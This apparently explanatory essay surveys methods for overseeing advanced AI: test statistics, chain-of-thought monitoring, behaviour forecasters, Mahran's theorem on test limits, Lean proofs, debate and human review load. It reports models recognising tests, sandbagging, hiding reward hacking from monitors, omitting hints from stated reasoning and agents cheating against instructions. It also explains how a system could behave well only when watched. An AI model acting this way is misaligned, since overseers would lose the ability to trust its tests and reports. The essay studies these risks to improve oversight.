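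A system may also have kinds of failure that nobody has seen. The statistician I. J. Good, using an idea of Turing's, developed a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure each turned up exactly once in 3,000 runs, the estimated chance that the next run will produce a new kind is 0.4%.

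*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for deciding when to stop testing. Testers keep drawing inputs at random and updating an upper bound on the chance of a new failure. They stop when the bound is low enough, and the method limits the probability that they stop too early. This helps overseers who can't follow the system's reasoning, because they don't have to imagine the failure in advance.

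All these calculations assume that future cases resemble past ones. If a bank tests a system on questions from British customers and then lets it trade shares, the bound no longer applies. The bound also does not automatically cover a new version of the system. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on similar statistical certificates for AI agents, warns that the certificates depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that changing them can substantially change the certified result.

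The record may also not include the most dangerous opportunities. If a system has never had the chance to copy itself to another company's computers, the fact that it hasn't done so is no evidence that it wouldn't.

### Systems that recognise tests

A weather simulation runs the same way whether or not anyone is checking it, but an AI system may be able to detect when it is being tested and change its behaviour, like a driver who slows down for a speed camera.

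In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time. People did better, at 92%. The second International AI Safety Report warned in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Five months later, hundreds of the agents in the Hugging Face incident spent days trying to deceive a scoring system.

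Recognising a test is a problem only if the system then behaves differently. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an experiment by Cameron Tice and colleagues in which a system did. They told Mistral Large, a language model, to do its best on a test, but left a developer's note that gave it a reason to do badly. It underperformed, then returned to full performance when they deleted a phrase saying that somebody was monitoring its answers. They tested one model in one artificial setting, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

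Even imperfect recognition can make a clean record misleading. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of real cases, recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 3,000 tests, there are only about 150 in which it might misbehave. The chance that it gets through all of them is

0.99<sup>150</sup> ≈ 22%.

The overseers would then conclude that the system fails at most 0.1% of the time, when its real failure rate is ten times as high. If it recognised every test, it would be certain to pass.

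More tests don't solve the problem if the system treats them all alike. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is in a test. Everything the testers then observe depends on that strategy, so combining many kinds of test cannot reveal anything beyond it. For example, a system that has decided to behave well during tests will mostly show good behaviour, however many different tests it is given.

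Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by replaying requests from real users. They can also monitor the system after its release, when it faces real cases. Monitoring works well for common, minor failures, which the company can correct, but it helps less if a single failure could be disastrous.

### Reading the chain of thought

Overseers can examine some systems' written reasoning as well as their behaviour. Many language models produce this text, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is usually in ordinary language, so people can read it and look for signs of what the model will do next.

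In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to watch for cheating by another that was learning to write programs. The monitor caught 60% of a set of known cheats when it saw only the other model's actions, and 95% when it could read the chain of thought. The model being trained often wrote openly that it was going to trick the tests rather than solve the problem.

The researchers then penalised the model for writing such thoughts. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. So a company that penalises bad reasoning may lose the evidence of bad behaviour without stopping it.

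Models can also leave things out of their stated reasoning without any such training. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an apparently sensible argument for an answer the model had chosen at least partly because of the hint.

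Even the steps a model writes down may not determine its answer in the way they seem to. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers changed a model's written reasoning and often got the same answer. In others, models reached correct answers after writing reasoning that people could not understand. More capable models do not necessarily give more faithful accounts of how they reached their answers.

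A chain of thought is therefore better at revealing a bad plan than at showing that there isn't one. If a model writes that it will delete the records to avoid detection, overseers should probably stop it. If it writes nothing suspicious, it may have had no bad plan, or it may have left the plan out.

A model will find it harder to leave a long plan out of its written reasoning than a short one, just as some models can multiply two large numbers only by writing down the steps. But as models become able to do more in a single pass through their networks, they need to write less. They may also learn what a monitor is looking for.

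Chloe Li and colleagues tested whether models could do badly on purpose without being caught by a monitor, another model that read their reasoning and answers. Mahran reports that the monitor missed 2% to 6% of the attempts that lowered a model's score when the models did not know about the monitor, and 16% to 36% when they did. For most models, trying to hide what they were doing also made them worse at lowering their scores.

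This evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Overseers who learned to rely on earlier models' chains of thought would have to check whether their methods still worked on the new model.

### A forecaster that explains nothing

The text might also contain useful information that an ordinary reader doesn't notice. Levy and colleagues trained a "behaviour forecaster", a model that reads one record of another model's reasoning and predicts how that other model would behave if it were run again. The forecaster outputs only numbers, with no explanation of why the model reasoned as it did.

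The researchers tried two tasks. In the first, the forecaster had to predict how likely the model was to repeat its answer if asked the same question again. To check the prediction, they ran the model ten times on that question. If seven runs agreed, each of those seven had a consistency of 6/9, or 67%, because six of the other nine runs gave the same answer.

In the second task, the forecaster had to predict how much the answer depended on each part of the question. The researchers removed one part at a time and ran the model ten times without it. If the model gave a particular answer in all ten original runs but in only four after they removed a sentence, that sentence scored 0.6. A sentence that made no difference scored 0.

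The questions came from three datasets: TreeCut (mathematical word problems), FEVEROUS (factual claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia), and RuleTaker (artificial logic puzzles). The researchers mainly studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, which has about 7 billion parameters. They repeated the main comparison on two of the datasets with Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 2 billion.

For comparison, they asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models, to make the same predictions from the same records. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means a forecaster put all the cases in the right order and 0 means its order was no better than random.

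| Model and task | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, giving the same answer again | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo, effect of removing part of the question | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Qwen, giving the same answer again | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen, effect of removing part of the question | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

The forecaster did better in every row, and each prediction took less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that the larger models used. Its lead on the second task with OLMo was small, and Claude was slightly better at predicting whether OLMo would repeat its answers on FEVEROUS. When the researchers asked OLMo to read its own reasoning and predict its behaviour, it did much worse than the forecaster or any of the larger models, so asking a system what it will do may be a poor substitute for studying it.

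In another test, the researchers gave OLMo hints and asked forecasters to predict whether it would have answered differently without them. A forecaster they adapted from the second task scored 0.800, against 0.768 for Claude and 0.668 for GPT-5.4. This matters because models often don't mention the hints they use, as the hint experiments showed.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning records contain information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their results support this more strongly for one task than for the other. When they showed the forecaster only the question and answer, its score for predicting repeated answers fell from 0.568 to 0.316. On the other task, hiding the reasoning but otherwise presenting the text in the same way lowered the score only from 0.723 to 0.714, apparently because the question and answer contained most of what the forecaster needed.

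An overseer could use such a forecaster much as Durán and Formanek suggest using an opaque simulation. She could check its forecasts against what the model did, without understanding the forecaster or the model's reasoning. If the forecaster predicted that the model would probably not give the same answer to a medical question again, she could send the question to a doctor.

An overseer would need to check a forecaster again whenever the subject changed. One trained only on FEVEROUS and TreeCut scored 0.005 when predicting how consistent OLMo would be on RuleTaker, no better than guessing. After more training on RuleTaker itself, it scored 0.438.

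The method would also be harder to use on a superintelligence. The forecasters started as copies of the model they were predicting, and worked less well when they started from random settings instead. A forecaster for a superintelligence might therefore have to be a modified superintelligence, and its overseers would need some reason to trust it. Training also requires many examples of the behaviour in question. Researchers can run a logic puzzle ten times, but they can't collect thousands of examples of a system seizing a power station. Finally, a system trying to avoid oversight would have a reason to mislead the forecaster, which OLMo did not.

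### Mahran's theorem

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued in 2024 that tests can show what an AI system is at least able to do but not the most it can do. The reason usually given is that testers may not have found the right way to bring out an ability. Mahran's is that testers can only judge differences they can see.

In one of his examples, a marker grades solutions that each end in a digit from 0 to 9. The working can be valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution. She looks only at the final digit, so she can tell just ten apart.

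Suppose the marker tests three students by showing them a solution and asking for one that looks the same to her. Carla notices both the working and the digit, while Dev notices only the digit. If both always reply with valid working and the correct digit, their replies are identical for all 20 solutions, so the marker cannot discover that Carla notices more than Dev.

Emil misreads every 8 as a 3. A student can hide a distinction he sees, but Emil can't respond to one he misses, so he has to give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in whether they end in 3 or 8. The marker sees these solutions as different, so at least one of his replies will look wrong to her.

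Mahran states the result generally by dividing all possible inputs into groups whose members a system cannot tell apart, and doing the same for its evaluator. A system that passes the matching test on every input must be able to make every distinction the evaluator makes. It may also make many more that its replies need not reveal, so the test sets no upper limit. No other test that the evaluator can grade would reveal more about which distinctions the system makes.

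The proof assumes that the evaluator tries every input, which is impossible when the system is a language model. It also assumes that the system's reply depends only on how it perceives the current input, so it can't carry memories from one question to the next. The evaluator must be able to perceive the replies, and each of her groups must contain at least one reply available to the system. To hide its extra distinctions perfectly, the system needs information about how the evaluator perceives things and the ability to work out the right replies.

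Random replies weaken the floor slightly. If Emil guesses between 3 and 8, he has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing both questions. If the marker asks each question five times, his chance falls below 1 in 1,000.

The floor is also less informative than it sounds, because a system can distinguish questions without being able to answer them. A program that copies its input word for word passes the matching test perfectly, even if it can't add. Mahran accepts this, and claims only that a system must distinguish two questions with no correct answer in common to get both right.

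For overseers, it matters more that tests do not set an upper limit on what a system can do. Suppose the hidden distinction is between a test and real use, instead of between valid and flawed working. If a system can tell them apart by some detail that the evaluators don't notice, it can behave one way in everything they check and another way afterwards. Passing the tests would not show that it lacked this ability. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a system cannot do something must assume that the system is cooperating.

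A second marker who looks only at the working would help, because together the two markers could tell all 20 solutions apart. If Carla cooperated, they would learn that she reads the working. But if she kept replying with valid working, she would fail on every flawed solution, just as Dev would, so the markers still could not tell whether she was hiding something or had never noticed it.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. The central proof is short, and the conclusion fits what people already believed about tests. It is less clear how far the conclusion applies to real models, whose perception is a matter of degree and which may lack the information about their evaluators needed to fool them completely.

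The theorem also applies only to evidence from the behaviour of an unchanged system. Tice and colleagues added random noise to the numbers inside models that they had instructed to underperform. Noise ordinarily makes a model worse, but these models often improved, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability. Mahran also recommends records that the system cannot alter, such as a log on a separate computer. The theorem does not cover checking a computer for network hardware either, because the result does not depend on how well the system hides what it knows.

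## How far do proof checkers, debate and AI assistants extend what people can check?

Test records and forecasters help people decide how far to trust a system whose reasoning they cannot follow. For some questions, people don't need to trust the system because they can check its answer themselves, even though they could never have found it.

In October 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk in which, by the usual account, he did not say a word. He worked out 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 on a blackboard, then multiplied two other numbers next to it:

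193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

The two results matched. Cole later said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". But anyone in the audience could confirm them in a few minutes by long multiplication, without knowing how he had found them or whether he was honest.

An overseer could check a superintelligence's work in the same way if every answer came with evidence like this, but many plans have no such short check. Someone can prove that a chess position is checkmate in one by pointing to the move, but to prove that White can force a win in 40 moves, they have to deal with every reply Black might make, and there are far too many to list. The only complete check of a plan to stop an epidemic may be to carry it out, and some of the harm might not appear for decades, as with the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Limit predictions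 are particularly hard to check, because no single example can show that something will never happen.

Sometimes a short check exists but is hard to think of. In 1975, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime number has a short proof that it is prime. For a large prime, checking this proof is much faster than the obvious method of trying every possible factor. Overseers could ask a superintelligence to find evidence for its claims that is similarly quick to check, though nobody knows how many of those claims have such evidence.

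### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and symbols, and skip steps they expect readers to fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and each line has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, so a computer can check it.

Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks each step. The kernel could not have found the proof and has no information about its purpose, but it will reject an invalid step whoever wrote it. So people who rely on Lean have to trust the kernel and the axioms, the basic assumptions from which the proof starts, but they don't have to trust the proof's author, even if the author is a superintelligence.

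A writer can leave a gap in a Lean proof by typing "sorry", so readers should check that none remain. When OpenAI released formal proofs of ten results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no sorries.

Until recently, writing formal proofs took too long for most research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to put the 166-page paper into Lean by hand, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI did it in 17 hours using its model GPT-6 Astra. Cook's estimate is rough, since he assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as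 much effort as a page of a textbook. But even if it is ten times too high, the work would take people more than 13,000 hours.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. On average, each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

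OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day, leaving 719. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure at the end of November. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, roughly 216 still depend on ordinary written proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without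 a Lean proof.

OpenAI accepts that some of those results may be wrong, and it has had trouble judging its models' written proofs before. In February 2026 it published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts later rejected one attempt that the company had been confident about.

Experts also have to be able to read the proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the 722 manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If specialists struggle with manuscripts in their own subjects, an overseer with a general education would have little chance of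 understanding them. A Lean proof avoids this difficulty because Lean's kernel can check it even if no person has managed to follow it.

### Whether the theorem says what people meant

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement above it. It can't check that this statement is what people wanted to know.

For example, a programmer might use Lean to prove that a bank balance can never go below zero. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting 3 from 2 within them gives 0. If the programmer has recorded balances as natural numbers, the theorem is true and the proof is valid, but a customer might still be able to overdraw a real account, and someone has to read the definitions to notice this.

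Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe another gap, between a formal proof and the written proof that comes with it. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that

*x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They also gave it a bad proof, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. At *x* = 0 the expression is 1 but the supposed factorisation gives −1. They asked the model to put this argument into Lean. It used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as confirmation of the written proof would have been wrong.

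Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper states a stronger bound than the code establishes, and at another the code reaches a different bound by a different method. They say the Lean code does not show that the paper is right, but they do not say the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen says he thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

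This hardly matters to an overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because the Lean proof is enough. But it matters a lot if she relies on the written version to understand why the theorem is true, or uses one of its intermediate steps elsewhere.

A mismatch in the statement is worse. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous prize problem in mathematical physics. The Lean code appeared in November. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, points out that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes a weak kind of existence proof, and argues that OpenAI's model produced exactly that kind. If the critic is right, the announcement is misleading even if every step of the proof is valid.

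People could have that argument because the prize problem has an official description to compare with the theorem, but nobody has written one for "the system will not hurt anyone". An overseer would have to define harm, people and the relevant parts of the world precisely enough to prove something about them, and a superintelligence might find a harmful act that the definitions left out.

Formal proof is more promising for verifying limits on computers. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. If AI systems wrote the proofs, engineers might be able to verify much larger programs, including the sandboxes meant to keep AI agents off the internet.

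The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works properly. In 2018, researchers described Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in common processors that let programs read memory they were not supposed to access. A proof about the software alone could not have ruled them out. So verifying a sandbox can remove a whole class of mistakes, but overseers still have to ask what the proof assumes.

### Debate

Debate is a method for questions that have no formal proof. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018).

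1. Two AI systems give different answers to the same question.
2. They take turns to argue, and each tries to expose a mistake in what the other has said.
3. Each reply narrows the disagreement, until it comes down to one point that a person can judge.
4. The judge rules on that point, and the system that wins it wins the debate.

Supporters of debate hope that the argument for a false answer always has a flaw and that an honest debater can point the judge to it. The judge then doesn't have to follow the rest of the argument.

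Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a program that takes a trillion steps, far too many for an overseer to work through by hand. She asks both systems what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If their answers differ, at least one has made a mistake in the first half, and if they match, the mistake must be in the second. She then divides that half in two and asks again. Because 2<sup>40</sup> is slightly more than a trillion, after about 40 rounds the systems disagree about a single step, which she can check herself.

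Debate lets people check much more with little extra effort, but only if one of the systems gives the right answer. If both give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement for a person to judge.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time and memory a computer needs to answer them, to show how much debate could add. They assumed a judge whose time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single adviser gives this judge a proof to check, the judge can settle the questions in a class called NP. For example, the judge can confirm that a number has a factor below some limit, because the adviser can name the factor. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Most computer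 scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

Debate can let a judge check more than a single adviser could show them. To prove that White can force a win in 40 moves, a single adviser would have to list a winning answer to every possible reply. Two debaters can instead play the game, one choosing White's moves and the other Black's. If White can force a win, a perfect player will do it whatever Black tries, so the judge only has to watch one game and recognise checkmate.

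Real debaters do not argue perfectly, and real judges can be wrong about the final point. A dispute about whether an email would upset a customer may also never come down to a point with a clear answer.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win even if the judge makes no mistakes. The dishonest debater gives a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The other debater knows that the argument must have a flaw, because its conclusion is false, but can't find it.

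Cole's number, 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, is a good example. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it was not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. In a debate in 1900, when nobody knew the factors, the dishonest side could claim that the number was prime. A number that is not prime must have a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which in this case is about 12.1 billion. The dishonest debater would then divide the numbers from 2 to 12.1 billion into 1,000 equal ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor.

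The honest debater knows that at least one of these 1,000 statements is false, but not that it is the sixteenth. If she challenges the wrong range, the judge checks it, finds no factor and rules against her. Here she could win by presenting Lucas's proof instead, but in other disputes she may have no separate proof.

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computing even if its opponent has vastly more. It works only if the human judgement can be broken down into clear steps. In 2025 they proposed prover–estimator debate, which deals more directly with hidden flaws.

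In this version, one system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Over 1,000 ranges, these estimates imply that about one of the claims is false, so the estimator can express well-founded doubt about the whole argument without knowing which claim is wrong.

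The researchers proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The list of ranges is not stable, because its conclusion depends on the difference between 99.9% and 100%. Even an honest prover trying to show that some other number was prime would need a better argument than a list. Nobody knows how many of the questions overseers care about have stable arguments.

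### How well judges do in experiments

Irving and colleagues also ran a very simple experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters who could see the whole picture argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal pixels to a judge, a small program that saw only six pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when they were chosen in a debate.

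Later experiments used language. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

These debaters had an advantage because they had read something the judge hadn't, and they could quote it. A superintelligence's advantage would also come from better reasoning, which is harder to convey by quoting. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker language models as judges of stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but when everyone had the same information, judges did not reliably do better with a debate than by answering alone.

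Salman Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people who already had opinions to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some judges heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, while others talked to a single adviser. The debates made judges 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate. On the COVID-19 claims, people who began with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15 points, while sceptical people gained at most about 5. So debate can help against a misleading adviser, but an overseer who is already convinced that a system is safe, or dangerous, may be harder to correct.

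In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They set language models of different strengths against each other in four games and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. They then estimated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still.

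| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Finding a malicious flaw hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A chess player rated 400 points below their opponent can expect to score about 9%, and in three of the four games the overseers did little better than that. Their chances fell further as the gap widened. Risks also accumulate along a chain, as they do in a long plan. If ten independent links are each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 35%.

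The exact percentages will not carry over to a superintelligence, since they come from simple games and from curves fitted to the results. Real overseers, unlike Mafia players, can also choose the rules. They can demand a formal proof, keep a system off the internet or switch it off. The study still gives reason not to assume that a slightly weaker overseer will nearly always be good enough.

### Whether the assistant can be trusted

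Most of these methods let people check one AI system only by relying on another. Formal proof is an exception because the proof checker's kernel is simple enough for people to inspect. In a debate, the judge has to hope that at least one side is both honest and capable. An overseer who asks an AI assistant to review a plan depends entirely on the assistant unless she can check what it tells her.

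AI assistants don't always follow instructions. The Next Web reports that when DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 unproved statements in Lean, 14% cheated after being told not to. Cheating is easier to catch in a formal proof than in a review of a business plan, which the same agents might be asked to write.

Two assistants may also make the same mistake. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An overseer who uses a second model to check the first may therefore gain less as the models improve.

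A much weaker assistant may instead reject good work because it can't follow it. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the most striking results among the 722 manuscripts. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that the model called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may have been right, but its verdict alone doesn't show whether the proof is false or too difficult for the model to follow.

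People can get round some of this by asking an assistant where to look instead of what to believe. Bastounis and colleagues suspected that one step in the Navier–Stokes paper did not match the Lean code, so they asked GPT-6 Astra. In under three and a half minutes, it pointed to the lines in the paper and the code that differed, which they then checked themselves. They didn't need to trust the model, because a false alarm would only have wasted their time. But if it had found nothing, that would have been weak evidence that the step matched the code.

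### Who has time to check?

Checking an answer takes much less time than finding one, but it still takes some. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review.

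The company reached its target after ten months. By then, AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| At least one automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
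| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. There was more code than people had time to read, though nobody had decided that they should stop reading it.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a bug fix soon afterwards. This may mean that the AI reviewers were good, or that much of the old human review had achieved little. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. They would also miss a flaw hidden on purpose, which might do nothing until long after the study ended. The study covered only one company, which gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools.

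Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no reviews or comments from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers were making fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not AI had helped write it. It also found that AI-written changes were less likely to get a human review, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor had submitted.

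*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this kind of oversight also makes people worse at overseeing. Users whose agents keep asking for permission get into the habit of clicking "approve", which the paper calls approval fatigue. They begin to take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work itself, so they are less able to recognise mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed the same problem in automated factories, where operators of better machines were less prepared for the rare occasions when the machines failed.

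This position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation or from people's own reports, but it identifies a burden that debate and AI review do not remove. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 important decisions a day and a person needs ten minutes to judge the disputed point in each. That is 167 hours of judging a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. One judge can cover 48 decisions in a shift. If one of the 1,000 is disastrous and she picks at random, she has less than a 5% chance of reviewing it. She could ask an AI assistant to choose the most suspicious cases, but then she would have to trust its choice.

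Mitchell and colleagues want companies to rotate overseers before they tire, give them regular practice and build in pauses that make them think. All of this slows the work. A company could also have its AI systems do only as much as people have time to check, but it would lose much of the speed it was paying for.
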